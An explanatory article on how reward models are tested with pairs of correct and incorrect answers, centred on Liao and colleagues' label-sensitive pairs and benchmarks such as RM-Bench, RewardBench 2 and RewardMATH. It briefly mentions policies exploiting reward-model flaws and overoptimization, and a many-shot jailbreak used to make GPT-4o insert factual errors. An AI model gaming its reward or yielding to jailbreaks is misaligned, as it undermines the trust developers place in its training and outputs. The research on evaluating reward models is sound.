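# Testing reward models on pairs of correct and incorrect answers

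## Reward models, policies and pairs that differ in their answer

A reward model is a machine-learning model that scores an answer to a prompt, or picks the better of two answers. Developers use its output to train another model, called the policy. The policy is a language model that writes answers, and training adjusts its weights so that its answers earn higher scores. Reward models came into wide use with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the method used to train ChatGPT. Helpfulness and tact are hard to define with a rule, but most people can say which of two answers is more helpful or tactful.

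Developers usually test a reward model before they train a policy on it. In one common test, they take questions with known answers, give the reward model one correct and one incorrect answer to each, and count how often the correct one scores higher. This takes little compute because it needs no training run. The meaning of the result depends on how reward models work and on what differs between the two answers.

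### The training loop

RLHF starts with a language model that can already follow instructions. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the training loop. The policy generates an answer to a prompt from a dataset. The reward model takes the prompt and answer together and returns a score, normally one for the whole answer. A frozen copy of the starting model computes the probability of the same text, and a penalty for drifting from that model is subtracted from the score. An optimisation algorithm then updates the policy's weights, and the loop repeats with new prompts, often for thousands of batches.

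The update raises the probability of answers that scored above the policy's average and lowers the probability of those that scored below it. If the reward model gives a high score to a confident wrong answer, the update makes such answers more frequent, just as it would for a correct answer.

Write x for the prompt, y for the answer, r for the score, π for the policy and π₀ for the starting model. The training then tries to maximise

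average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of the logarithm of π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) over answers the policy writes. It is zero when the two models give each answer the same probability, and it grows as the policy moves towards answers the starting model rarely produced. The number β sets the strength of the penalty. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact solution, in which the ideal policy produces each answer with a probability proportional to π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β).

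Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers, which the reward model scores 2.0 and 0.5, and the starting model gives each of them half the time. At β = 1, the ideal policy gives the higher-scoring answer 82% of the time. A weaker penalty, β = 0.5, raises that to 95%, and a much stronger one, β = 5, lowers it to 57%. If the starting model instead gives the lower-scoring answer 90% of the time, the ideal policy at β = 1 gives the higher-scoring answer only 33% of the time, even though the reward model's scores are the same.

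Lambert reports that developers have dropped the penalty from many long training runs on reasoning problems, partly because the rewards in those runs are less prone to overoptimization, which is training past the point where a higher reward still means better answers.

### Learning a score from preferences

Reward models are usually trained on comparisons, in which annotators see two answers to the same prompt and mark the one they prefer. To train the reward model for InstructGPT, the system that preceded ChatGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 prompts, and annotators ranked four to nine answers to each. Ranking four answers yields 6 pairs, and ranking nine yields 36.

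To build the reward model, developers take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They then need a way to get from "this answer beat that one" to a number for each. The standard tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952:

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / (exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b)))

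Dividing top and bottom by exp(r(a)) turns the right-hand side into 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b)))), which is the logistic function σ applied to the difference between the scores. Training minimises the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the annotators' actual choices:

loss = −log σ(r(preferred answer) − r(rejected answer))

In the earlier example, answer a scores 2.0 and answer b scores 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the formula gives answer a an 82% chance of being preferred. If the annotator did prefer a, the loss is 0.20. If the annotator preferred b, the loss is 1.70, and the correction to the score difference is about four and a half times as large. Training therefore makes the largest corrections on pairs that the reward model currently ranks in the wrong order.

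The probability and the loss depend only on the difference between the two scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes neither, so a score of 2.0 is not good or bad in isolation. Zeng and colleagues point out more generally that many reward functions fit a set of comparisons equally well until someone fixes the score of one reference answer. The loss also compares only answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't make scores for different prompts comparable.

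The formula also depends on assumptions about the people who made the comparisons. Zeng and colleagues derive it from a model of choice in which a person perceives the worth of each answer plus some random noise. If the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve, the model gives exactly the Bradley–Terry formula. Giving each answer a single number also assumes that preferences are transitive, meaning that anyone who prefers a to b and b to c also prefers a to c. Real annotators' preferences may not be transitive, and Lambert calls the formula a useful approximation.

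Developers can also train on pairs that don't come from human preferences, by labeling a correct answer "preferred" and an incorrect one "rejected". Lambert points out that the result is still an ordinary Bradley–Terry reward model, since the formula and the loss are unchanged.

### Kinds of reward model

A scalar reward model returns one number per answer. *RRC* (2026), a paper on building rewards from rankings, calls these models "discriminative". A related type, the outcome reward model, gives at every token (a word or piece of a word) a probability that the answer will end up correct. Developers train it on single answers marked right or wrong, so training doesn't require pairs.

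A process reward model scores each step of the reasoning, typically as correct, neutral or incorrect. According to *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* (2025), the step labels come from people, other models or simulation. Comparing two whole answers requires combining their step scores, and the method can decide which answer wins. Suppose one answer has step scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, and another has 0.6 for all three steps. The first answer wins on the mean score, 0.67 to 0.60, but loses on the minimum, 0.2 to 0.6.

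A generative reward model is a language model that writes its verdict as text, often after some reasoning. Its prompt typically contains the question, two answers and instructions for judging, and its output ends by choosing one answer or declaring a tie. Lambert notes that generative reward models tend to score lower than the other kinds on tests of reward models. Still, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of Chinese open-weight models, describes abandoning scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to verify, its developers use the policy network itself as the generative reward model, guided by a rubric.

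A reward model can be of more than one kind. For example, *ScalePRM* (2025) presents a process reward model that also writes out its reasoning as it verifies the steps. Policies trained with it averaged 41% on three sets of mathematics problems, compared with 38% for policies trained with the true answers as reward.

Unlike a learned reward model, a rule-based checker is not trained. For mathematics, a short program extracts the final answer, compares it with an answer key and returns 1 or 0. For code, the checker runs the code it is given against a set of tests. One training system may use both checkers and learned models. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), another open model, was trained with rule-based checkers for logic, code and instruction following, model-based verifiers for science and mathematics, and a generative reward model for tasks with no verifiable result.

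Checkers make mistakes too. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) lists the usual ones: a program may misread the final answer, it usually ignores the intermediate steps, and no set of software tests is complete. Still, a learned reward model is often unnecessary where a good answer key exists. The accuracy test draws its questions from areas with an answer key, because the tester knows which answer is right only in those areas, even though the reward model may be used mostly on questions that have no key.

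### Rationale, label and two kinds of pair

An answer to a checkable question often has two parts. The rationale is the written reasoning, and the label is the checkable final answer that follows it, such as "positive", "entailment" or a number. These terms and the example below follow *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning with Label-Sensitive Reward for Natural Language Understanding* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2024). The example question is what sentiment a film review expresses. The reviewer calls the film special and a "melancholic film noir", and says it recalls *Memento*, a well-regarded thriller. The correct label is "positive".

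| Answer | Rationale | Label |
|---|---|---|
| A | The word "special" sets a tone of admiration and implies that the film stands out. | positive (correct) |
| B | Describing the film as special and likening it to *Memento* expresses a positive view. | positive (correct) |
| C | The phrase "melancholic film noir" conveys deep dissatisfaction. | negative (incorrect) |

Answers A and B form a rationale-sensitive pair because they give the same label to the same question but reason differently. A and C form a label-sensitive pair, as do B and C, because one answer ends in a correct label and the other in an incorrect one.

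Ranking A against B requires deciding which rationale is more reasonable, and careful people may disagree, whereas ranking A against C requires only the answer key. This makes label-sensitive pairs convenient for testing. But A and C differ in their rationales as well as their labels. A reward model could score A higher because its argument is sounder, because the word "positive" suits a review that calls a film special, or because of a difference in tone or length that happens to go with correct answers, and the ranking would be the same in each case.

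Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the reward model scores the correct answer above the incorrect one. It is a form of what Shang and colleagues call ranking accuracy.

### Three claims to keep apart

A report of high pairwise accuracy on label-sensitive pairs invites three claims:

1. The reward model ranks these pairs correctly.
2. The reward model judges reasoning.
3. A policy trained on the reward model will behave well.

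Accuracy directly measures how well the reward model ranks the pairs, leaving aside ties and sampling error. The other two claims need separate evidence, because either can be false even when the ranking is good.

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where two models reach the same verdict for different reasons. A user had asked for short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. A human expert preferred the second of two responses and gave four points of comparison, including that the first response left out the product's name and broke the limit. OpenAI's models o3 and o3-mini, acting as judges, also picked the second response. The reasons o3 listed matched three of the expert's four points, while o3-mini's matched none. o3-mini praised the emoji and the clear layout, and credited the response for saying that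 it kept to the limit, without counting the characters. Across the full test the two models had similar accuracy, so a count of correct verdicts would not have distinguished them, but o3-mini's agreement with human reasons was almost 50% lower. The pairs were ranked by human preference, with no answer key, and the reasons a model lists may not be what produced its verdict.

The claim about the trained policy also depends on the starting model and the learning algorithm, which the test doesn't involve. Shang and colleagues prove, for a simplified kind of policy, that wrong scores on answers the starting policy almost never writes have a negligible effect on training. A wrong score on an answer it writes often can have a large effect, for instance by drawing the policy towards a bad answer with a high reward. Either mistake counts as one wrong pair in the pairwise accuracy.

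## The 2024 experiment that named label-sensitive pairs

Liao and colleagues introduced label-sensitive pairs in 2024 while trying to improve language models at natural language understanding, a group of tasks that includes judging the sentiment of a review. They first used the pairs to train reward models, then tested the reward models' accuracy to explain why the resulting policies had improved. They report scores for both the reward models and the policies on the same tasks, so readers can also check how closely the two sets of scores are correlated.

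All eight tasks have an answer key. In Movie Reviews and SST-2, the model decides whether a film review is positive or negative, and in AppReviews it predicts an app review's star rating, from 1 to 5. In AGNews, it sorts news articles into four topics. In MRPC, it decides whether one sentence paraphrases another, and in QQP, whether two questions are duplicates. In MNLI, it decides whether one sentence entails a second, contradicts it or does neither. In STS-B, it rates how similar two sentences are in meaning, from 0 to 5.

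### Why ordinary preferences taught little about labels

The main experiment used five open base models with six or seven billion parameters each: LLaMA2, ChatGLM3, Mistral, Baichuan2 and Bloom. OpenAI's GPT-4 wrote rationales for the correct labels, and Liao and colleagues fine-tuned each base model to write a rationale followed by "The answer is:" and the label. These fine-tuned models were the starting policies.

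Fine-tuning on rationales and labels gave an average score 0.79 points higher than fine-tuning on labels alone. That benefit may not be general. In *Investigating the Impact of Rationales for LLMs on Natural Language Understanding*, Shi, Bian and colleagues (2025) also put the rationale before the label, on Chinese-language tasks. Their seven-billion-parameter model averaged 80.0 over five tasks when trained this way and 88.5 when trained on labels alone. They attribute the drop to rationales having many more tokens than labels, so that errors in the label hardly affect the total loss. When they calculated the two losses separately and added them, rationales did help.

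For the ordinary RLHF baseline, Liao and colleagues sampled five answers to each question from the starting policy and had GPT-4 rank them in place of human annotators. The instructions listed accuracy, coherence, logicality, factuality, relevance and completeness as criteria but didn't give the correct label.

In more than 75% of the sampled pairs, both answers ended in the same label, as one would expect from a policy that is already good at the task. If a policy answers a yes-or-no question correctly 87% of the time, independently on each attempt, two of its answers agree 77% of the time. At 95% correct, they agree about 90% of the time. A ranking of two answers with the same label can only reflect their rationales, so most of the preference data trained the reward model on which rationale GPT-4 ranked higher. The policies' test scores, however, depended only on the labels.

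Liao and colleagues call this problem "objective mismatch", a term Lambert and Calandra (2023) had applied to RLHF in *The Alignment Ceiling*. Lambert and Calandra use it more broadly, to describe how developers train the reward model, train the policy and choose the final evaluation largely as separate steps, and tend to assume that success at one step carries over to the next. Training a reward model on more relevant pairs addresses the link between the reward model and the evaluation, but leaves open whether a more accurate reward model produces a better policy.

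### Writing rationales for wrong labels

To get pairs with different labels, Liao and colleagues picked a wrong label for each question and had GPT-4 defend it. They asked for a rationale "in a confident tone (regardless of the true answer)". In one rationale, GPT-4 argued that a "melancholic film noir" must have left the reviewer dissatisfied. GPT-4 sometimes refused, so they trained a simple classifier to remove the refusals. If the refusals had stayed in the data, a reward model could have scored well just by recognising them.

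For tasks with a fixed set of labels, the researchers drew the wrong label at random from the others. For the two rating tasks, they added 3 to the correct score, then added a random number between −1 and 1, and subtracted 5 if the result exceeded the top of the scale. In their example, the correct similarity score is 2.8 and the random number is 0.3, so the sum is 6.1, which becomes 1.1. A wrong score is therefore either 2 to 4 points too high or 1 to 3 points too low.

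Anyone who knows this rule can sometimes pick the correct score without reading the sentences. If the two scores are less than 2 points apart, the higher one is correct, and if they are more than 3 points apart, the lower one is. A scalar reward model sees one answer at a time and can't use the gap, but a generative reward model that reads both answers could learn to. For AppReviews, the rule ends by rounding to a whole number. Taken literally, it gives about a quarter of two-star and three-star reviews a wrong rating of 0, which isn't on the scale.

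Liao and colleagues then trained a second reward model for each base model on the label-sensitive pairs. Below, the "preference reward model" is the one trained on GPT-4's rankings, and the "label reward model" is the one trained on label-sensitive pairs. Their training sets also differed in size (119,975 pairs versus 95,200), and one kind of model went through its data ten times while the other went through once. These differences could explain some of the gap in accuracy.

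### Accuracy rose by 11 points and policy scores by less than one

The test used label-sensitive pairs that were kept out of training. The table shows the pairwise accuracy of both reward models for each base model. The last column gives the difference in average score between the policy trained with the label reward model and the one trained with the preference reward model.

| Base model | Preference reward model | Label reward model | Gain in accuracy (points) | Gain in policy score (points) |
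|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2 7B | 80.92% | 91.66% | 10.74 | 0.68 |
| ChatGLM3 6B | 75.00% | 90.20% | 15.20 | 0.38 |
| Mistral 7B | 80.78% | 91.39% | 10.61 | 1.01 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 81.46% | 90.18% | 8.72 | 0.57 |
| Bloom 7B | 77.75% | 88.73% | 10.98 | 0.82 |

On average, accuracy rose by 11.25 points and the policy score by 0.69, or about seven more correct answers per thousand questions on most of these tasks. This small improvement was fairly consistent across the 40 combinations of model and task, with the policy score rising in 34, staying the same in five and falling in one. The 40 results are not independent, because all five models answered the same test questions. Liao and colleagues also tested two other model sizes, and the label reward model again gave the better policy, by 0.35 points for LLaMA2 13B and 0.76 for Bloom 3B.

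Liao and colleagues use the accuracy results to explain the policy results. On average, the more accurate reward models did produce better policies. But if accuracy were the main cause, one would also expect the policy to gain most where accuracy gained most, and across the five models it didn't. ChatGLM3 had the largest gain in accuracy and the smallest gain in policy score. The paper doesn't report the correlation between the two gains, but its figures give a value of about −0.5. Five points are too few to support a trend, and the correlation is negative only because of ChatGLM3, since it rises to about +0.65 without that model.

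The same comparison is possible by task. These figures are averages over the five models, calculated from the published scores.

| Task | Gain in reward-model accuracy (points) | Gain in policy score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Movie Reviews | 2.4 | 0.5 |
| SST-2 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| MNLI | 3.6 | 1.0 |
| AGNews | 6.9 | 0.3 |
| MRPC | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| QQP | 9.3 | 0.5 |
| AppReviews | 22.2 | 1.5 |
| STS-B | 37.6 | 0.5 |

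AppReviews fits Liao and colleagues' explanation well, with a large gain in accuracy and the largest gain in policy score. It also had the most room for improvement, because the starting policies got only about 69% of the ratings right. STS-B doesn't fit, and the correlation over all eight tasks is only about +0.2. Leaving out STS-B raises it to about +0.7, and leaving out AppReviews as well turns it slightly negative. Any conclusion about the link therefore depends on how one treats these two tasks, which are also the two with the unusual rule for wrong answers.

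Reward models with very different accuracy can produce policies with nearly the same score. On STS-B, Bloom's preference reward model ranked 50.46% of the pairs correctly, about chance, and its label reward model ranked 93.97% correctly, but the policies trained with them scored 88.96 and 89.04, respectively. ChatGLM3's preference reward model ranked 46.80% correctly on the same task, below chance, yet its policy scored 90.14 after training, compared with 90.10 before.

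Mistral shows the opposite on Movie Reviews. Its two reward models were almost equally accurate, at 90.94% and 90.78%. These percentages fit a test of 618 pairs, which would make the difference a single pair. Yet the policy trained with the slightly less accurate reward model scored 93.3, and the other scored 92.1. In two other cases, Bloom on Movie Reviews and Baichuan2 on SST-2, the label reward model was also less accurate than the preference reward model but produced the better policy.

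### Limits of the comparison

These mismatches are weaker evidence against accuracy than they look, because training changed the policies so little. The starting policies already averaged between about 84 and 88, and training raised the average score by 0.06 points with the preference reward models and 0.75 points with the label reward models. With changes this small, ordinary variation between training runs could hide a real link or create a false one.

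The small changes also help explain why a reward model with chance-level accuracy did no visible harm on STS-B. If its preferences among scores are unrelated to the truth, they push the policy's scores up on one question and down on the next, and much of the effect cancels out. A reward model with a consistent error, such as favoring high scores, could do far more harm at the same accuracy.

Each policy also trained on all eight tasks at once. Training on SST-2 could have helped it on Movie Reviews, since both tasks involve classifying film reviews as positive or negative. Mistral's label reward model was slightly more accurate than its preference reward model on SST-2, so the policy's gain on Movie Reviews may have come partly from its SST-2 training. Separating these effects would require training a separate policy on each task.

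*SemEval-2017 Task 1* (Cer, Diab and colleagues, 2017) describes the scale that human annotators used for STS-B. A score of 5 means that two sentences are completely equivalent, 4 that only unimportant details differ, and 3 that some important information differs or is missing. Each point on the scale is a whole category, and every wrong score in Liao and colleagues' pairs is at least one category away from the correct one. If people scored a pair of sentences 4, for example, the rule produces wrong scores between 1 and 3.

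A policy that is already good at STS-B probably makes most of its mistakes closer to the correct score than the wrong answers in the label-sensitive pairs. During training, the reward model then has to rank answers such as 3.6 and 4.2, a comparison those pairs never contain. It could reach 94% on them and still do little to improve the policy. The usual metric for the task makes the comparison harder still, because Cer and colleagues measure the correlation between a system's scores and the human ones, which ignores any constant error. A system that scored every sentence pair exactly half a point too high would still have a perfect correlation.

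Liao and colleagues also don't explain how they made the test pairs, which they describe only as held-out pairs of correct and incorrect answers. The only method they give for making label-sensitive pairs is the one they used for the label reward model's training data, so they very likely made the test pairs the same way. If so, the label reward models were tested on the same style of answers they were trained on, with GPT-4 defending both the right and the wrong label, while the preference reward models were trained on answers written by the policies. Some of the 11-point gap would then reflect familiarity with the format.

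The quality of a rationale may also reveal that its label is wrong. When Shi and colleagues compared prompts for generating rationales, they found that incorrect labels led to redundant and incoherent text. They used a different model, Tencent's Hunyuan-turbo, but GPT-4 may have had similar trouble arguing for a wrong answer. If so, a label reward model could have learned to recognise the strained arguments GPT-4 writes when told to defend a wrong label. This would help on the held-out pairs, but much less on a policy's own mistakes, because the policy wrote its rationale without being told which answer to defend.

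### Better labels without better rationales

Liao and colleagues also compared the quality of the rationales. They gave GPT-4 a question with two answers, one from a trained policy and one from its starting policy, in random order, and had it choose the better answer or call them equal. Policies trained with the preference reward model won 39% of the comparisons and lost 26%. Policies trained with the label reward model won about 30% and lost about 30%, so training did not improve their rationales on average. Liao and colleagues expected this because the label reward model had learned nothing about which of two rationales with the same label people would prefer.

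Mistral's rationales may even have got worse. Its policy had the largest gain in score from the label reward model, but it won only 31% of the comparisons and lost 41%. The judging criteria included accuracy, so GPT-4 could give credit for a better label as well as for better reasoning.

The findings call for some caution because GPT-4 wrote the rationales for the starting policies, ranked the answers for the preference reward models, and judged the results. A policy trained on GPT-4's preferences has an advantage when GPT-4 is the judge. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that experiments with human annotators and judges are still needed.

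To improve labels and rationales together, the researchers trained another set of policies with both reward models, combining their scores in a formula that includes a cap. Some limit is sensible because the two scores aren't on a common scale. In a plain sum, the reward model whose scores vary more would dominate, and a policy could make up for a wrong label with a very high-scoring rationale.

Policies trained with the mixed reward kept most of the gain in labels. They scored 0.60 points above policies trained with the preference reward model alone, compared with 0.69 for policies trained with the label reward model alone. Their rationales won 38% of comparisons against the starting policies and lost 26%, almost the same as with preference training. The rationales won 34% of direct comparisons with those of the preference-trained policies and lost 33%.

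Other researchers have found it harder to get both. Somayajula, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Improving the Language Understanding Capabilities of Large Language Models Using Reinforcement Learning*, first trained a chat version of LLaMA2 7B with the answer key as the reward, which Liao and colleagues' comparison doesn't include. The policy reached 96.4% on SST-2. For STS-B, they set the reward to 2.5 minus the distance from the human score, so an answer 0.3 points off earned 2.2 and one a full point off earned 1.5. Unlike the label-sensitive pairs, this reward distinguishes a near miss from an exact answer.

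They then replaced the key on SST-2 with a learned reward model. GPT-4o had ranked the training answers by correctness and broken ties by placing answers with an analysis above bare labels. The reward model's training data therefore included many label-sensitive pairs. GPT-4o's average rating of the policy's written analyses rose from 3.48 to 4.10 on a five-point scale, but the policy's accuracy fell from 96.4% to 89.7%. Somayajula and colleagues suspect that 5,000 questions were too few to train the reward model well, and that the policy may have exploited its flaws.

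Ye, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, report similar difficulties on reasoning tasks. Rewarding only the final answer raised accuracy without reliably improving the reasoning, because flawed reasoning that reaches the right answer still earns the full reward. Simply adding a process reward model's scores to the reward made training unstable. They instead use those scores only to choose which answers to train on, favouring answers whose step scores agree with the correctness of the final answer.

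Liao and colleagues' example of the mixed reward suggests that what a judge considers a better rationale may have little to do with the label. The STS-B question compares "Someone is greating [sic] a carrot" and "A woman is grating an orange food". The policy trained with the label reward model gave a similarity of 1.000 on the grounds that the two actions were different, although both sentences are evidently about grating. The policy trained with the mixed reward also gave 1.000, but its answer was more thorough, in neat Markdown, with an extra point about the "semantic field" of food. On the annotators' scale, that score is for sentences that share a topic but little else, such as one about a woman playing the violin and one about a young lady who enjoys listening to the guitar.

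## Building pairs of correct and incorrect answers

Liao and colleagues produced their wrong answers by telling GPT-4 to defend a wrong label, and a reward model may have learned to recognise the strained arguments that resulted. Other ways of building pairs can also let a reward model rank them correctly without working out which answer is right, for example when the wrong answers tend to be longer or the model was trained on the same questions.

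### Where the wrong answers come from

Telling a model to defend a wrong label works for any question that has an answer key, but the whole rationale then has to support the mistake. Testers can instead put an error into a correct answer and leave most of the text alone, as Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) did for the chat questions in *RM-Bench*. GPT-4o answered factual questions, then added factual errors in response to a jailbreak prompt, which used many examples to get around the model's training. Human annotators checked both versions and dropped the question if either failed. In one pair, the correct answer says that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition, and the wrong answer changes only "superposition" to "entanglement". One reward model scored them 4.48 and 4.47. Adding a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics raised the wrong answer's score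 to 4.66.

Reward models seem to detect deliberate errors more easily than accidental ones. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report this in *RewardBench 2*, a test with 1,865 prompts in six domains, most of which have one correct answer and three wrong ones. For the factuality domain, they collected errors that models made by accident and errors that models made when told to be subtly wrong. The questions were hardest when all the wrong answers contained accidental errors, but there were too few of these questions, so the final set includes both kinds of error.

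To collect natural mistakes, a tester samples several answers to each question, checks them all, and pairs a correct one with an incorrect one. Liu and colleagues did this with GPT-4o for the mathematics and code questions in RM-Bench. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, did it on a larger scale for the correctness set of their benchmark, PPE. They took questions from five public benchmarks with automatic checks, covering general knowledge, mathematics, science, coding and instruction following. Four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o mini, each wrote 32 answers per question. The finished set has 2,555 prompts and 81,760 answers. The accuracy test draws five pairs per prompt, and both answers in a pair come from the same model. Frick and colleagues argue that such "unforced" errors resemble those a reward model is given in training, while artificial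 errors may have their own biases. The method only works on questions that a model sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, so it excludes very easy and very hard questions.

The mistakes can also come from many models. *Evaluating Robustness of Reward Models for Mathematical Reasoning* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2024) introduced RewardMATH, which gives each problem one correct solution and nine wrong ones. The wrong solutions came from 14 open and closed models, according to *Confidence as a Reward* (2025). A reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores the correct solution above all nine wrong ones.

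Several of the same researchers later compared 16 ways of building a test in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025). They had a policy write 1,024 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems. Each of 14 reward models then picked the answer it scored highest from larger and larger samples. As the samples grew, the researchers measured how far the reward model's scores diverged from the true accuracy of its picks. The table shows how well the results of some of the test designs predicted this gap for a policy based on Mistral 7B. An r² of 1 would mean that the results predict the gap perfectly, and 0 that they don't predict it at all.

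| Correct answer | Wrong answer or answers | r² |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.03 |
| Written by a person | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.25 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite of the human solution | One, by GPT-4 without RLHF | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | One, by Gemma 2 27B | 0.50 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | One, by Qwen1.5 7B | 0.68 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | One, by a randomly chosen model | 0.82 |
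| GPT-4o's rewrite | One GPT-4o answer in three styles | 0.21 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | Three, by randomly chosen models | 0.92 |
| GPT-4o's rewrite | Nine, by randomly chosen models | 0.94 |

With only 14 reward models, the difference between 0.92 and 0.94 means little. The spread is harder to dismiss when every wrong answer comes from a single model. The r² could then be 0.18 or 0.68 depending on which model wrote the answers, and there is no obvious way to predict which. Adding answers also seems to be a good use of a fixed budget, since Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* that adding answers per prompt helped more than adding prompts.

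The most relevant mistakes for a developer who plans to train a particular policy are that policy's own, because the reward model will have to score them. However, these mistakes change during training. A test for comparing reward models in general needs answers from many authors.

### Establishing which answer is correct

Label errors limit the measured accuracy. If a share e of the pairs have their labels swapped at random, a reward model with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e. With 5% of the pairs swapped, a perfect reward model scores 95%, and one with a true accuracy of 80% scores 77%. Such errors can be common even in widely used data. RewardMATH's project page cites a finding that about 20% of the annotations in PRM800K are wrong. RewardBench, the predecessor of RewardBench 2, takes its mathematics pairs from that dataset.

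A tester with an answer key still needs a way to decide whether a response matches it. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) tests this step by giving a verifier a question, the reference answer and a single response, and checking whether it judges the response correctly. A popular rule-based program, math-verify, was right on 84% of responses with numerical answers, 72% with algebraic expressions, 19% with multiple-choice answers and 9% with text answers. Half the responses of each type are correct, so a program that rejected everything would score 50%. The last two figures presumably count cases where math-verify returned no usable verdict as errors. The program was written for mathematics, so a tester who applied it to multiple-choice questions would need to check its output.

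Language models did much better when they could see the reference answer. Qwen3-32B reached 95.8% with it and 78.9% without it. Even with the reference answer, models tended to reject correct responses that listed several values in a different order or left an expression unsimplified.

Checking answers carefully takes a lot of work. For their own labels, Yan and colleagues had 22 models answer 8,000 questions and used a language model to provisionally judge each response. At least two people then judged four responses per question, two provisionally correct and two incorrect, and a third person settled disagreements. The final set has 1,000 questions, each with one correct and one incorrect response.

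For code, unit tests replace the answer key. For questions with neither, testers have to build a standard. The mathematics questions in RewardBench 2 came from real users, so Malik and colleagues sampled five answers from each of several strong models and took the most common result as correct. A program that looks for exact matches can misjudge answers that differ in rounding or units, so they had a small language model compare the answers with that result. Because the small model made mistakes too, they checked every question by hand. This also guards against questions on which most models make the same mistake. For factuality, they used GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet as judges and discarded the roughly 30% of questions on which the two disagreed. This probably removed many of the subtlest errors along with the bad labels.

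Mathematical proofs are even harder, and Yan and colleagues left them out. In *Proof-RM* (2026), language models label the proofs, and people check the labels separately for each combination of problem source, generation method and model.

Some questions have many correct answers. RewardBench 2 includes 102 of these in a domain called Ties, with prompts such as "Name a color of the rainbow". Part of the score depends on whether the reward model scores every correct answer above every incorrect one. The rest depends on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is larger than the gap between the best-scoring and worst-scoring correct ones. Scores of 2.1 for "red", 1.8 for "green" and 0.9 for "brown" would meet both criteria. If "green" dropped to 1.0, the ranking would still be right, but a policy trained with the reward model would gain much more reward by switching from "green"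 to "red" than by switching from "brown" to "green".

A response can also be labeled correct despite bad reasoning. *DuaShepherd* (2025), a paper on scoring the steps of mathematical solutions, found several solutions with correct final answers but low scores for their steps. It suggests that current models can make a mistake along the way and still recover. On multiple-choice questions, a model can also guess. Frick and colleagues try to limit this by discarding most prompts on which fewer than 10% or more than 90% of a model's answers were correct. The lower limit works well for questions with an open answer, where lucky guesses are rare. On a question with four options, though, random guessing would get about eight of 32 answers right, so the prompt would be kept. The science benchmark in PPE has four options per question, and most reward models scored lower on it than on the other four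 benchmarks, with a best accuracy of 63%. Lucky guesses may be part of the reason, since nothing in their reasoning would show that they were correct.

Answers with correct labels but flawed reasoning can stay if the test is only about labels, but a reward model that gives them lower scores for the bad reasoning will do worse on the test. It is better to have someone read the rationales of all or a sample of the correct answers and move the flawed ones to a separate set. Pairs in that set can help show whether a reward model gives more weight to the reasoning or to the label.

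### Matching length, style and author

In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, a person wrote each correct solution and GPT-4 without RLHF wrote each wrong one. People skip steps they can do in their heads, so their solutions are shorter. Kim and colleagues count 219 tokens in the average human solution and 407 in the average machine-written one. A reward model that favoured short solutions could therefore score very well without checking any mathematics.

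RewardMATH replaces the human solution with a rewrite by GPT-4, so both the correct and incorrect solutions are machine-written. *AceMath* (2024) notes that accuracy on the original pairs had passed 95%, while most reward models scored about 30% or lower on RewardMATH. Part of that drop comes from the scoring, since random choice gets 50% with one wrong answer and 10% with RewardMATH's nine. If the nine comparisons were independent, a reward model that won each of them 87% of the time would beat all nine on about 30% of problems. Because all nine involve the same correct solution, the true pairwise accuracy is probably lower than 87%.

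To remove the effect of the scoring, *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) picks one of the nine wrong solutions at random for each of RewardMATH's 483 problems, which brings chance accuracy back to 50%. Changes in rank don't depend on the scoring either. One small reward model, Oasst-rm-2.1-pythia-1.4b, was among the best on RewardBench but scored lower on RewardMATH than the model that came last on RewardBench. Its accuracy fell sharply when Kim and colleagues replaced only the human solutions in the original pairs, and they attribute the drop to a length bias.

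Liu and colleagues handle style in RM-Bench by producing every answer in three versions. GPT-4o's original is detailed and uses Markdown formatting. A second version has the formatting removed, and a third is a short summary. Comparing each version of the correct answer with each version of the wrong one gives nine accuracies. These are the results for one reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1, on the chat questions:

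| Correct answer | Against a concise wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer | Against a detailed wrong answer with Markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | 83.6% | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Detailed | 99.5% | 66.1% | 49.7% |
| Detailed with Markdown | 100% | 80.3% | 66.7% |

The average is 72% on the diagonal, where the styles match, and 19% above it, where the wrong answer has the fuller style. A tester who used only one of these cells could report a figure anywhere from 2% to 100% for the same reward model and the same facts. The best model at the benchmark's launch averaged 74.7% with matched styles and 46.6% when the wrong answer had the fuller style.

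Restyling an answer exposes style bias well but adds little evidence about correctness, because every version contains the same mistake. This may be why, in Kim and colleagues' comparison, three restyled answers gave an r² of 0.21, while three answers by different models gave 0.92.

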